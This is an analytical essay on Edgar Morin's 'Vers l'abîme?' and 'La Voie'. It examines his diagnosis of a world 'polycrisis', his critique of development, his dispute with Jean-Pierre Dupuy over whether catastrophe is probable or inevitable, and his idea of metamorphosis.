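# Edgar Morin's "Vers l'abîme?" and "La Voie": probable catastrophe, metamorphosis and a change of course

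## Morin, the two books and the crisis they describe

*Vers l'abîme?* ("Toward the Abyss?", 2007) and *La Voie* ("The Way", 2011) are books by the French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin. In both, he argues that humanity's present course will probably, but not certainly, lead to a chain of catastrophes, and that the way out would be a transformation as deep as a caterpillar's into a butterfly. The first book is mostly diagnosis, which the second renews before adding a long programme of reforms.

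Morin was born in Paris in 1921 and joined the Resistance and the Communist Party at twenty, during the German occupation, according to the author's note in *A via*, Record's Brazilian edition of *La Voie*. The party expelled him in 1951 for his anti-Stalinism, though he dated his own break to 1950 in an interview with CNRS Le Journal, *Edgar Morin ou l’éloge de la pensée complexe*. He made his career at the CNRS, the French national research centre, which promoted him without a doctorate because it accepted his book on death, *L'Homme et la Mort* (1951), as equivalent to a thesis. His main work, *La Méthode*, runs to six volumes and took him nearly thirty years. He died on 29 May 2026, aged 104 (Boursorama, *Mort d'Edgar Morin, monument centenaire de la vie intellectuelle française*, 2026). At the national tribute on 3 June, President Macron praised him as a man who never gave in to "the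 truth of a single camp" (Boursorama, *Hommage à Edgar Morin*, 2026). Zaretsky's appreciation in the American Jewish newspaper The Forward, *In the course of his 104 years, he resisted the Nazis* (2026), treated Morin's life as an expression of his philosophy.

Morin called that philosophy "complex thought", using "complex" in the sense of the Latin *complexus*, woven together. He told CNRS Le Journal that universities and ministries divide knowledge into isolated subjects and so lose sight of problems that run across them. To show what context adds, he cited a thesis about French ministerial aides, who stamped pressing files U for urgent, but soon needed TU for very urgent, and then TTU. The story could pass for an office joke, but in context it is evidence of how a whole civilisation has come to live under time pressure.

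Three working rules that matter for both books follow from this. Two things can oppose each other and also need each other, so a contradiction may be a sign of a deep problem rather than a mistake. A whole has properties its parts lack (living things can reproduce, unlike the molecules they are made of), but it can also stifle abilities the parts had. Every action is a bet, because the surroundings react to it and may turn it against the person who acted.

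### The two books

*Vers l'abîme?* is a 108-page book in the series Carnets de l'Herne, according to its catalogue record, Open Library's *Vers l'abîme?* (2007). The publisher's sheet for the Spanish edition, Paidós' *¿Hacia el abismo?* (2010), describes it as a collection of texts, and the Panamanian sociologist Díaz Pinzón, who reviewed that edition, counted ten chapters. The text most likely to be among them is an article of the same title that Morin wrote for Le Monde, translated into Portuguese as *Rumo ao abismo inevitável?*. It mentions the Kenya attacks of November 2002 and treats the Iraq war as still to come, which dates it to the winter of 2002–03. Díaz Pinzón's summary of the book's opening covers the same subjects as the article in nearly the same order, from science and industry to ethnic and religious war, the Middle East and terrorism.

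A second likely source is a lecture that Morin gave in Florence in November 2002. Morin (2019) published it in Spanish, with a later text on hope, in *Más allá de la globalización y del desarrollo, desesperanzas y esperanzas*. The lecture resembles the book's argument about globalisation and development, but Morin repeated himself so much that the resemblance proves little about which text a passage came from. Gonod (2008), in *Change or Founder*, gives the order of the themes: the crisis of modernity, the reform of thinking, globalisation and the world-society, then the "politics of civilisation" as an answer to the years after 11 September 2001. So at least part of this diagnosis is older than the financial crash of 2008, and the war on terror is prominent in it.

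Fayard published *La Voie* in January 2011, and Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 10325* (2011) gives its length as 308 pages. Its 28 chapters fall into four parts, on the politics of humanity, on thought and education, on society, and on how people live. In the preliminary pages, Morin (2011) admits to gaps and probably errors and asks readers to report them. He calls the book a first version that could guide a second volume, a sort of encyclopaedia of promising initiatives "destined to remain" unfinished. He wrote that the second volume was beyond his strength and that a competent committee should take charge of it. The sociologist Sabah Abouessalam was the main author of the first volume's chapters on poverty and on cities. In a March 2011 review, *This Way, Please!*, Nguyen The (2011) noted that the book was on many top-ten lists but had so far drawn very little response from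 intellectuals and politicians.

### One economy and nobody in charge of it

Morin distinguishes *mondialisation*, which began in the late fifteenth century with the conquest of the Americas, from *globalisation*, its latest stage, which he dates from 1989 and the fall of the socialist economies. Capitalism then spread across the continents under neoliberal policies while fax, mobile phones and the internet connected the markets, and each development accelerated the other. In Morin's view, together they unified the planet technically and economically.

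In the Florence lecture, Morin argues that the planet has the hardware of a world-society but lacks the software. A society needs a territory full of communications, and the planet has become one. It needs an economy, and a world economy exists, but nobody governs it, whereas national societies governed theirs by law. It needs an authority that can decide, and the United Nations is only the beginnings of one. It needs law, but Morin could find only one region, Antarctica, that belonged to humanity in common. He overstates this a little, since the 1982 convention on the law of the sea gives the deep seabed much the same status. Last, it needs people who know that they share a fate. Nuclear weapons and the ruin of the biosphere threaten everybody, but few people are aware that they share this fate.

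The process that installed the hardware also hinders the software. Peoples who feel pressure from a Western model fall back on nation, ethnic group or religion, while keeping the weapons and the machines. Yugoslavia broke up along such lines just as the markets joined. Morin adds a second cause, the collapse of faith in Progress, which had seemed to guarantee the best possible society in the West, a radiant future in the East and emancipation in the South. When all three hopes failed, people lost their sense of a future and turned back to their roots.

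Morin describes the ungoverned world as a spaceship Earth driven by four engines that nobody controls. He told his audience in Florence that the ship has no pilot and that its passengers are fighting. In *La Voie* the engines are science, technology, the economy and profit, and behind them are four human thirsts, for knowledge, power, possession and riches. All four engines do good as well as harm. Science has enlightened people but has also produced nuclear weapons, and the economy has created both unprecedented wealth and extreme misery.

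Morin's list of engines changed over the years. In the lecture and the Le Monde article, they are science, technology, *industry* and the economy. By 2011 profit had replaced industry, and in his foreword Morin dated the version with profit to the 1990s. Naming profit as an engine directs the criticism at capitalism, because profit is a motive rather than an activity that a state can license or tax, as industry is. The crash of 2008 probably contributed to the change, since in the same pages Morin blames a financial capitalism detached from the real economy. The newer list is also less tidy, because profit is hardly separate from the economy in the way that science is.

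Nguyen The objected that a professional economist would not recognise the economy as uncontrolled, because rules and taxes surround investment everywhere, and too much regulation may even cause some shortages of money. He thought the claim made sense only from a global, "almost biological" point of view. This narrower claim seems right. Thousands of national rules can restrain parts of the economy while nobody controls the whole. The 2008 crisis is decent evidence for this, since banks in every rich country had supervisors. But there are exceptions. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments changed the course of part of world industry by phasing out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

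### Crises that feed one another

Morin calls the result a "polycrisis", meaning several crises that feed one another, so that nobody can understand or treat one of them alone. Before either book, Morin and Kern (1993) had already called the entanglement of the world's problems "the problem of problems" in *La agonia planetaria*, a chapter of *Terre-Patrie*. *La Voie* lists crises of the economy, the biosphere, population, cities, the countryside, religion and politics, among others, but the claim that they form a polycrisis depends on the links between them, which a list alone does little to show.

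Links that Morin states in different places in his introduction can be combined into a loop. In a poor country, landowners replace food crops with industrial monocultures for export. This drives out small farmers who owned little but fed themselves from mixed plots. They move to the slums of a huge city, where their poverty becomes destitution. Uprooting breaks the old ties of mutual help and nothing replaces them, so crime grows. People with a precarious present and no believable future retreat into ethnic, religious or national identity, antagonisms harden, and hatred makes war more likely. States that fear one another guard their sovereignty, so no common authority emerges to regulate the world economy. Export farming then keeps spreading, which starts the loop again.

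This mechanism is intelligible, and its first steps have occurred in many places, but Morin measures none of it. Many migrants move to cities for wages and schools without having been evicted. The step from slum to fanaticism is the weakest, because he offers no evidence that the people who drive religious or ethnic wars come mainly from the uprooted poor. One weak link is also enough to damp a loop, yet Morin assumes amplification throughout. His conclusion that catastrophe is probable, meaning that a well-informed observer would infer it if present processes continue, depends heavily on that assumption.

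In January 2024, at 102, Morin had not softened his view. In *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée* (Morin, 2024), he wrote that the world was still heading for disaster, with more wars, a warming climate and authoritarian regimes on the rise.

### The case against development

Morin thinks development, which most governments would say poor countries need, is part of the problem. He describes the usual view of development as a train, with technical and economic growth as the locomotive and well-being, social harmony and democracy as the wagons. He objects that growth can happen without the rest. In Florence he gave the examples of Chile under Pinochet and the Soviet Union under Stalin, and by 2011 he had added China.

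Planners rely on growth rates and income statistics, which leave out joy, suffering, dignity and whatever people do for themselves or each other without payment. Morin joked to his Florence audience that no one has invented the *cupidon*, a unit in which a person might report sixty cupidons of love for somebody.

Morin's moral criticism is more serious. He sees solidarity and responsibility as the two sources of morality, and he argues that development erodes both. It frees individuals from their communities without creating new ones, and it makes them specialists who answer only for their own small part of the work. The model is also Western, and it treats Western societies as the goal of history at a time when many of their members are comfortable but unhappy and look for help in psychotherapy, yoga or Zen. Morin writes, "The solutions we want to bring to others have become our problems."

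Morin also criticizes "sustainable" development. He grants that the adjective brings in the biosphere and future generations, and that this has real ethical weight, but he compares it to a soothing ointment because the underlying goal stays the same. He uses cars as an example. If the Chinese owned three cars for every four people, as Americans did, China alone would have 1.1 billion cars, compared with 800 million in the whole world at the time, and roads and parking would take up about as much land as rice. This is a better argument against copying American car use than against development that gives people trains, and Morin himself wanted public transport, renewable energy and health services to grow.

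Morin is fairer to development than his slogans suggest. *La Voie* credits it with creating zones of prosperity and new middle classes, letting people choose whom they marry, freeing them from unconditional obedience to their families, and raising great democratic hopes. He warns against idealising traditional societies, which have their own injustices and authoritarian habits. In Florence he accepted that quantity has to come first where food, medicine or health care is short. His formula was "better, but less" for the West and "more, but better" elsewhere.

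Defenders of development can reply that Morin underrates what the pursuit of "more" has already achieved. He cites a 2003 United Nations report which found 54 countries poorer than in 1990, and says that life expectancy had fallen in 36 of them. These disasters were real, but AIDS in southern Africa and the collapse of the Soviet economies explain a good part of them, and the figures were eight years old when he used them. Over a longer period, conditions have improved. World life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. The share of people living on less than $2.15 a day fell from about 38 per cent in 1990 to 8.5 per cent in 2024, according to the World Bank's poverty report of the same year. Development experts also count more than money. Since 1990 the United Nations has published a human development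 index that includes schooling and length of life. By Díaz Pinzón's account, Morin rejects "human development" as well, because he finds the same logic of accumulation in it.

The reply weakens Morin's case considerably. A child who survives is not a statistical abstraction, and the pessimistic passages of *La Voie* mislead readers about whether poor people's lives have become longer and less poor since 1990. China contributed more than any other country to the fall in poverty, but it is also one of Morin's main examples of development without freedom, so both sides can cite it. Someone can still accept all the defenders' figures and think that development is badly directed. Thirty years of rising averages do not show that the process can continue, or that it is not also heating the climate and spreading weapons that could undo the gains.

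Morin in fact calls globalisation both the worst thing that has happened to humanity and the best, because it has given everyone a common fate and, with it, a first reason to act together. His whole argument, from there to the remedy, fits into five sentences:

1. Science, technology, the economy and profit drive the planet, and nobody has the power to steer them.
2. If this continues, a chain of catastrophes is probable, but the probable is not the inevitable.
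3. A system that cannot deal with its vital problems either falls apart or changes into a richer one that can, and humanity might still manage such a metamorphosis and become a world-society.
4. Many reforms, in thought, politics, the economy and daily life, could join to form a new course that leads there.
5. No one can promise success, but improbable things have happened before, and that is reason enough to hope and to begin.

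## Is catastrophe probable or inevitable? Morin against Dupuy

Morin's hope depends on the distinction between a probable catastrophe and an inevitable one. He uses "probable" for what a well-informed observer would expect if present processes continued, and "improbable" for anything that observer would not expect but that could still happen. He puts no number on either, though in 2011 he called a catastrophic outcome "highly probable".

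This definition supports only a conditional claim, that disaster will follow if current trends continue. It does not establish how likely they are to continue, and a well-informed observer would know that trends often change. Someone in 1985 who extrapolated the growth of nuclear arsenals would have predicted more warheads for 2005, but by then Washington and Moscow had given up more than half of theirs.

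In his Le Monde article of 2002–03, Morin moves from a conditional claim to an unconditional forecast when he writes that all present processes lead to catastrophe. In *La Voie* he writes that all present processes are ambivalent and carry both risks and chances. The later claim is easier to defend, but it makes it harder to justify calling catastrophe "highly probable", because the observer would have to weigh the good effects against the bad, and Morin never does.

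### Dupuy's fixed future

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* in 2002. Readers usually summarise its position, enlightened catastrophism, as the view that we should treat a future catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it, and Morin read it in much the same way. He objected in Le Monde that a feeling of inevitability can make people passive, and that Dupuy identifies the probable too closely with the inevitable. Morin gives this criticism only a couple of sentences, which are not enough to dismiss Dupuy's own texts.

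Dupuy's main claim is that people can know a disaster is coming and still not believe it. In a paper he gave at Stanford in 2005, he cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war had seemed both probable and impossible right up to August 1914. This is awkward for Morin, because Bergson had already judged the war probable and that judgement did nothing to make it real to him. Dupuy also cites an English researcher who found that communities seem to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist.

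Successful prevention strengthens disbelief, because a disaster that never happens goes on looking impossible and the people who prevented it appear to have wasted their time. This happened to many of the programmers who repaired the year-2000 date bug. If disbelief is the obstacle, better forecasts will not remove it, and Dupuy concludes that people need a different way of thinking about the future. *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003) describes his method as reasoning as if a possible catastrophe will necessarily happen. He means this to restrict what may count as possible, and it does not justify treating every small fear as a certainty.

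The method needs two pictures of time. In the ordinary picture, time branches like a decision tree, and a warning describes a branch that people can still avoid. Dupuy's example is Bison futé, the French road-traffic service. It forecasts jams for Saturday, some drivers leave on Friday, and the jams don't form. Nobody calls the forecast false, because it described what would have happened if drivers had kept to their plans.

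In the other picture, which Dupuy calls "projected time", there is one fixed future. People's expectations of it shape their actions, and those actions must produce that same future. Mathematicians call such a self-consistent solution a fixed point. According to Dupuy, French economic planners worked this way after the war. They looked for an image of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to take the actions that would bring it about.

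A prophecy of doom apparently cannot work like this, because if people believe in the catastrophe and prevent it, it was never part of the fixed future, and there was nothing in that future to frighten them. Dupuy answers that people avoid the catastrophe "barring an accident", with a small chance ε that deterrence fails. If ε is zero, the catastrophe has no place in the future and cannot deter anyone. With any ε above zero, the future includes the catastrophe as an accident, and people who look ahead to it avoid it with probability 1 − ε. Dupuy insists on treating both outcomes as parts of a single, partly indeterminate future rather than as two branches, and he compares this future to a superposition of states in quantum mechanics. Fifteen years later, in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, he denied that probabilities apply to such a future at all, but he still wanted the "weight"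 of the catastrophe to be as small as possible.

Dupuy does not confuse the probable with the inevitable. He describes the catastrophe, seen from after the event, as both necessary and improbable, so he cannot be deriving its necessity from its probability. He moves instead from the possible to the necessary. This is a bolder step than the one Morin objects to, but Dupuy only reasons as if the catastrophe were necessary.

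The two men agree about passivity. In his 2020 article, Dupuy attacks the French "collapsologists", writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, had called collapse certain by about 2030. Dupuy thinks such announcements discourage people from acting and so make the disaster more likely. He also complains that some collapsologists credit him with the idea that regarding a catastrophe as certain gives the best chance of avoiding it. He calls this idea absurd because it confuses the certain with the necessary.

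Morin's objection still has some practical force. Few listeners will manage to believe that a disaster is necessary but not certain, and most will hear either that it is coming or that it probably is not. In 2020 Dupuy recommended announcing that people will avoid the disaster, with the disaster itself present only as a watermark. Dupuy, the catastrophist, thus gives catastrophe as little weight as he can, while Morin, who worries about fatalism, calls it highly probable. But Morin is making a forecast, while Dupuy is designing an announcement that people could act on.

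Dupuy has found a real problem to which Morin has no good answer. Morin's warning, like a Bison futé traffic forecast, involves no paradox but is easy to ignore. Yet Dupuy gives no evidence that people who adopt his picture of time act any sooner than people who hear an ordinary warning. His best illustration is the Cold War, when nuclear war nearly broke out dozens of times. Dupuy suggests that these near misses protected leaders from complacency, but the record fits equally well with the view of Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, who thought they had simply been lucky.

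### Marathon, Salamis and Moscow

Morin's case for the improbable rests mostly on history. In a 2016 text on hope, he recalls a chorus of Euripides saying that the expected often fails to happen and that a god finds a way for the unexpected. He then cites the Persian invasions of Greece, in which a huge empire attacked a few small cities and lost, first at Marathon in 490 BC and then at sea at Salamis ten years later, after its army had burned Athens.

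Morin wrongly has Spartans fighting at Marathon. They arrived after the battle, and the Athenians had only the small town of Plataea beside them. He also credits the victories with making possible the birth of democracy and philosophy. But Cleisthenes had reformed the Athenian constitution almost twenty years before Marathon, and Greek philosophy had begun about a century earlier in Ionia, so the victories can at most have protected them. The Persian wars are still a good example of surprise, since Herodotus reports that the oracle at Delphi first advised the Athenians to flee.

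Morin tells the story of Moscow more often, and he lived through the war himself. In the autumn of 1941 Hitler controlled most of Europe and his army was closing in on the Soviet capital. On 5 December General Zhukov counter-attacked and drove the Germans back, by as much as 200 kilometres in Morin's account. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two days later and brought the United States into the war. Morin gives three causes for the Soviet success:

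1. Resistance in Yugoslavia and Greece delayed the German invasion by a month, so that winter caught Hitler's army in front of Moscow.
2. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Japan, reported that the Japanese would not attack Siberia, which allowed Stalin to move troops west.
3. Stalin put Zhukov in charge.

Historians have long disputed the first cause. Hitler had ordered preparations to be complete by 15 May but did not invade until 22 June, about five weeks later. Martin van Creveld argued in the 1970s that shortages of equipment, especially vehicles, would have delayed the invasion anyway. A wet spring had also left rivers along the frontier in flood. The cold hurt the Germans, but it also helped them, because their tanks could move again when the autumn mud froze in November.

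The other two causes are better supported, although Morin simplifies them. Sorge's report was genuine and useful, but the Siberian divisions were only part of the Soviet reserves, because the Red Army had also raised new armies since June. Zhukov was a capable commander, but the army he faced had already suffered more than 700,000 casualties and was running short of nearly everything.

The new armies matter most for Morin's argument. In August 1941 Franz Halder, the chief of the German army staff, noted in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. A Soviet victory looked improbable partly because informed observers had bad information. The forces that saved Moscow already existed or were in training, under a state that could order them into battle. Anyone who draws hope from Moscow today should therefore be able to suggest where comparable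 uncounted forces might be. Morin's candidates are the many small local initiatives that no administration counts, but these have no common command and nobody knows their strength. Morin half concedes the point in *Que peut-on espérer au 21e siècle ?* (2022), the printed text of a lecture he gave in Rabat in 2012, where he tells the Moscow story and then grants that present conditions have nothing in common with those of 1941.

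Even a perfect example would prove little about the odds of escape. Suppose experts predict disaster in 1,000 separate situations, each time with 90 per cent confidence. If their forecasts are well calibrated, there will be 900 disasters and 100 escapes. If they are 99 per cent confident and equally well calibrated, there will still be ten escapes. A writer who needs only two or three examples could produce much the same chapter on the improbable in either case, although escape is ten times more likely in the first. Marathon and Moscow show that confident forecasts can fail. To learn how often they fail, Morin would have needed to count the cases in which people expected disaster and it happened, such as the many cities that resisted an empire and vanished.

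The improbable can also be disastrous. Morin remarks in Rabat that the great majority of economists failed to foresee the crashes of 1929 and 2008. He means this as a criticism of economics, but in both cases the improbable also happened instead of the probable. Even an observer who expects trouble may be wrong because what happens is worse than they expected.

### Five reasons for hope

Morin (2010) listed five reasons for hope in *Elogio de la metamorfosis*, an El País article published a year before *La Voie*, and repeated them at the end of that book. Such reasons can make rescue more likely or merely show that it remains possible, and Morin does not distinguish between the two.

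His first reason is the appearance of the improbable, with Athens and Moscow as the examples, and it only keeps the possibility open.

The second is humanity's creative power. Morin compares it to adult stem cells, which can produce new tissue but are mostly dormant. In *La Voie*, he locates this power especially in artists, inventors and other deviants. People can invent new ways of living, but they could also do so in societies that collapsed, so this power does not improve the odds unless something is now activating it. In the 2016 text Morin adds a poor and unnecessary argument, citing a remark he attributes to Einstein that humans use only 15 per cent of their brain's capacities. He admits that the figure is arbitrary but still takes it as a sign that the human mind is in its prehistory. There is no good evidence that Einstein said it, and brain scans show activity throughout the brain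 over an ordinary day.

Morin's third reason is crisis, which is supposed to do the waking. Here he does claim that something raises the odds, and plausibly, since people who see the old arrangements failing become readier to try new ones. But in the same sentence he says that crisis also wakes regressive forces, and in Rabat he describes people in a crisis turning to the past or waiting for a mythical saviour. Crisis makes large changes more likely in both directions. His example in *La Voie* is the movement against neoliberal globalisation that grew from the Seattle protests to the forums at Porto Alegre and Belém, though earlier in the book he concedes that this movement has not yet worked out its ideas.

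For the fourth reason, the virtues of danger, Morin relies on a line from Hölderlin's poem *Patmos*. In his French version, what saves also grows where danger *grows*, whereas the German has only "where danger *is*". The change turns a consolation into something like a law, and Morin explicitly concludes that the chance increases with the risk.

Taken literally, Morin's claim that rescue grows with danger is impossible, since the chances of catastrophe and of escape must add up to 100 per cent. A more charitable reading adds a third outcome, in which the world muddles through without collapsing or changing much. The chances today might be, for example, 40 per cent for catastrophe, 55 for muddling through and 5 for a deep transformation. If things got worse, the figures might become 70, 15 and 15. Transformation would then be three times as likely, as Hölderlin's line suggests, but the chance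 of avoiding catastrophe would have fallen from 60 per cent to 30. So even if Morin is right, everybody has good reason to prefer less danger.

He does offer a mechanism. As the danger comes closer, people see it more clearly and can react faster. This happened in 1963, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The mechanism works when the danger is visible, when there is still time to act after people notice it, and when somebody has the power to act. Dupuy explains why ecosystems may fail the second condition. They absorb damage for a long time and then tip over abruptly, so people notice the danger only when it is too late. Morin's own account makes the third condition doubtful, since he complains that the environmental conferences at Rio, Kyoto and Johannesburg produced awareness without decisions.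 Dupuy has the better argument about threats of this kind.

Morin's last reason for hope is humanity's longing for harmony, which he traces from paradises and utopias through socialism and communism to the youth revolts of the 1960s. This longing has lasted for thousands of years, so it cannot explain why rescue should be more likely now. It does mean that there will always be people willing to try, though Morin, a former Communist, knew that some of them had built repressive regimes.

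So only crisis and danger are reasons to think the odds might improve, and each can also make things worse. By 2016 Morin had reduced the list to three principles: the improbable, humanity's unused potential, and the possibility of metamorphosis.

### With or without hope

Morin was never very confident, and he grew less so. The foreword to *La Voie* is darker than its conclusion. In the foreword, he remembers looking as an adolescent in the 1930s for a third way between Nazism and Stalinism, until the war ended the search. He writes that a change of course is becoming more and more improbable, and he fears that the improbable outcome to which he has devoted himself may become impossible. If the *Titanic* sinks, he hopes that a bottle thrown into the sea might reach a world that has to start again. In the conclusion, three hundred pages later, he again calls salvation improbable but not impossible.

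The decline was not steady. In Rabat, a little over a year after the Arab Spring began, Morin ended by saying that hope was becoming more and more possible. But in Le Monde in January 2024, during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, he wrote that one could still imagine a change of course not long ago, but that it now seemed too late. He did not know whether the world's situation was merely discouraging or truly hopeless. He called for resistance "with or without hope" and compared the moment with 1940, when the first members of the French Resistance had no victory in sight. He still allowed that the unexpected could happen.

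This argument differs from the one in *La Voie*, where hope gives people a reason to begin. In 2024 Morin says people should resist whatever the odds, so he no longer needs his five reasons to justify acting. The odds still affect which actions make sense. If a change of course is possible, reformers should try to combine their efforts worldwide. If it is too late, they should protect what they can. Much of what Morin recommends in 2024 is protective, such as resisting lies and hatred, and keeping up "oases", small communities with some independence and networks of mutual help.

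Morin had also moved closer to Dupuy. He anticipated the charge of catastrophism and replied that people use the word to exorcise the evil and give themselves a false serenity. This is close to Dupuy's complaint that people do not believe what they know. Morin's old worry about passivity now applied to his own writing, since readers who learn from him that it seems too late have at least as good an excuse for doing nothing as Dupuy's readers have.

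## Metamorphosis: how a failing system might change instead of collapsing

In 2016 Morin called metamorphosis perhaps the most important idea today. It is the only one of his principles of hope that describes what a rescue would consist of. He uses the word for a change in which a system radically reorganises itself but keeps its identity and inheritance. The result is a metasystem, which is richer and more complex than the old system and can handle the problems that defeated it.

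The argument in *La Voie* has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that cannot deal with its vital problems either disintegrates or produces a metasystem that can.
2. The Earth system, as now organised, cannot deal with its vital problems.
3. So it will either disintegrate, which is probable, or undergo a metamorphosis, which is improbable but possible.

Morin lists five such problems: nuclear weapons, which are spreading and might pass into private hands; the degradation of the biosphere; an unregulated world economy; the return of famine; and ethnic, political and religious conflicts that could grow into wars between civilisations.

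Morin uses "cannot" to mean a political incapacity. He writes in the Le Monde article that humanity has the technical means to end hunger but not the political means. His example is Argentina, which during an economic collapse produced five times the food its people needed while a quarter of the children in Tucumán province suffered from severe malnutrition. But this example weakens the second premise. Argentina's government started a large income programme in 2002, the economy recovered, and official poverty roughly halved in four years. The country did rather better at feeding its children without becoming a new kind of society, so "cannot" may only mean "does not at present".

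Even if both premises are true, it follows only that the failing system will either disintegrate or undergo a metamorphosis. Morin thinks disintegration is likelier because he extrapolates from present trends, and he needs examples to show that metamorphosis is possible at all.

### A mechanism from cybernetics

Morin takes his mechanism, positive feedback, from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In positive feedback, a change has effects that strengthen it. If each round of a loop makes a disturbance 10 per cent larger, the disturbance doubles in about seven rounds. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. In El País's version of the 2010 essay, Morin appears to blame the world's troubles on "negative feedback". This is a slip, since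 he is describing processes that amplify and accelerate, and *La Voie* correctly calls the feedback positive.

According to Morin, positive feedback always leads a physical system to disintegrate. He credits the systems theorist Magoroh Maruyama with noticing that in human systems, the same runaway process can break up petrified structures and release forces that transform and regenerate. If this is right, the acceleration Morin fears might also make something better possible.

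Maruyama's best-known paper, *The Second Cybernetics* (1963), makes the distinction differently. In one of his examples, water collects in a crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, which then holds more water. Soil builds up, a tree takes root, and the roots widen the crack further. The process destroys the rock and produces a tree, without human involvement. Maruyama also gives a rule for telling which loops amplify a disturbance. A link is inverse if more of one thing leads to less of the next. A loop with an even number of inverse links, or none, amplifies the disturbance, and a loop with an odd number damps it. For example, more people in a city leave more rubbish, which breeds more bacteria and more disease, which leaves fewer people. That loop has one inverse link, so it damps the city's growth. Morin never checks his loops in this way.

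Morin is right that a runaway process can build as well as destroy, though wrong to confine this to human affairs. But positive feedback explains only why a system moves away from where it was, not where it ends up. Morin partly admits this in his Rabat lecture, where he says that runaway processes in society can lead to revolutions and transformations, but that no transformation is in sight for the moment.

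In the same lecture he defines positive feedback as a deviation that grows into an accelerating trend, and here he applies the idea more hopefully. Modern science began with five or six people, among them Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, who exchanged their work by letter. Learned societies followed within a generation or so, then university departments, and by the twentieth century science was one of the forces shaping the world. Christianity began as a small Jewish sect that Roman observers overlooked. These examples show well how a transformation can start, but like his examples of Marathon and Moscow, they leave out the failures, in this case the sects and circles of correspondents that came to nothing.

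### Caterpillars, molecules and the first states

Morin's favourite model is the caterpillar, which destroys much of its body inside the chrysalis while building another. Morin says it keeps its nervous system, which is roughly true, although the insect remodels its brain extensively. It can also carry learned behaviour through the change. In 2008 Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported giving tobacco hornworm caterpillars electric shocks together with a smell. Many of those trained late in larval life still avoided the smell as moths.

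Morin concedes that a butterfly's metamorphosis is organised in advance, whereas that of human societies would be uncertain and exposed to mortal dangers. He warns that humanity might fail in the act of giving birth to its future. A caterpillar already contains the clusters of cells that will grow into the butterfly's wings and legs, but no one has found an equivalent for a world-society.

A worse problem, which Morin doesn't mention, is that a caterpillar changes because it has eaten enough, not because it is failing. If a hornworm caterpillar starves before it reaches a certain weight, it delays the change, and if no food comes it dies. The caterpillar shows that a thing can reorganise itself radically and remain the same being, but it counts against the idea that systems transform themselves when they can no longer cope.

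The second model is the origin of life. In Morin's account, physical and chemical systems became more diverse and complex until they reached a limit, where they could only collapse or turn into a living metasystem. The new system had the same chemical ingredients but could reproduce, repair itself and know things about its surroundings. This is an odd example of rescue, because molecules have no vital problems to solve. Nobody yet knows how life began, so the "limit" is Morin's conjecture. Most of the Earth's chemistry also continued without collapsing or coming alive.

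The third model is the only one about people, so most of the argument depends on it. Morin writes that for millennia humanity lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers, without farming, cities, laws or states. Then, in the Middle East, the Indus basin, China, Mexico and Peru, several of these societies reached a new population density, united and became "historical societies", with farming, cities and states. In Rabat he adds that the process is poorly understood and surely involved domination.

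Archaeologists would spread this change over a much longer period. In the Middle East people were growing domesticated cereals by about 8500 BC, but the first cities and states appeared in southern Mesopotamia only in the fourth millennium BC. Farming villages without states lasted there for some five thousand years, about as long as the time since. States also arose at different times in different regions. Most specialists put China's first state after 1900 BC and Mexico's in the last centuries BC. In the Indus cities, excavators have found fine drains and standard weights but no clear palace or royal tomb, and they still argue over whether there was a state.

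Population density probably helped produce early states, but few specialists consider it a sufficient explanation. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1970 that crowding produced states where mountains, desert or sea hemmed farmers in, because people who lost a war could not move away and had to submit. James C. Scott, in *Against the Grain* (2017), stressed the role of cereals, which are easy to tax because they ripen above ground and all at once. In 2022, Peter Turchin and colleagues tested rival theories against data on several hundred past societies and found that productive farming and military technology were the strongest drivers of large, complex societies.

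Morin grants that people lost many human qualities when the old societies disappeared, and he counts war and slavery among the products of the change. He blames states too much for war, because people killed one another in groups before states existed. At Nataruk in Kenya, archaeologists found the remains of at least 27 hunter-gatherers from about 10,000 years ago, several with arrow wounds or broken skulls. But he leaves out the effect on health. Well before states arose, early farmers in many regions were shorter than earlier foragers and had worse teeth and more infections.

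Morin's argument requires that bands could no longer cope and that states solved their problems. The evidence fits at least as well with states that served the people who could collect grain and win wars, while foragers elsewhere managed for thousands of years until somebody took their land. If wars between neighbours did much to create the first states, their rise is also a poor guide to how a world-society might form, since it would have no neighbours. Morin would answer that common dangers can take the place of a common enemy, and perhaps they can, but the rise of the first states gives no example of it.

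Morin also says that this metamorphosis produced the warring states that now threaten humanity, so a metasystem can solve old problems and still create worse ones.

### Why not a revolution?

Morin finds metamorphosis a richer idea than revolution because it combines revolution's radical novelty with the conservation of life, cultures, and humanity's inherited thought and wisdom. He has the Soviet Union in mind. He told an audience in Rabat that the revolution of 1917 failed to create the free world it promised and collapsed after seventy years, giving way to a capitalism worse than the one it had abolished and a religion stronger than the one it had tried to wipe out.

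In the lecture, Morin also recalls the novelist André Gide's uncertainty about whether to begin by improving people or the conditions in which they live. The Soviets began with conditions, while the communes Morin saw in California in 1969 and 1970 began with people. Most of the communes quickly fell apart, except those with a religious basis. He concludes that neither approach works alone, and that a revolution would have to be cultural, moral, psychological and economic at the same time.

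This is a sensible lesson from a former Communist, but the contrast is less sharp than he makes it. Revolutions also conserve a good deal. Tocqueville argued in 1856 that the French Revolution had continued the kings' centralised administration, and Morin himself cites France in 1789 as an eruption of humanity's creative powers. His own models of metamorphosis also involve destruction. The caterpillar digests much of itself, and the rise of states ended most of the foraging societies in their path. The idea of metamorphosis expresses a wish for deep change in which nothing precious is lost, but it doesn't explain how to have both.

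### A society of nations that remain nations

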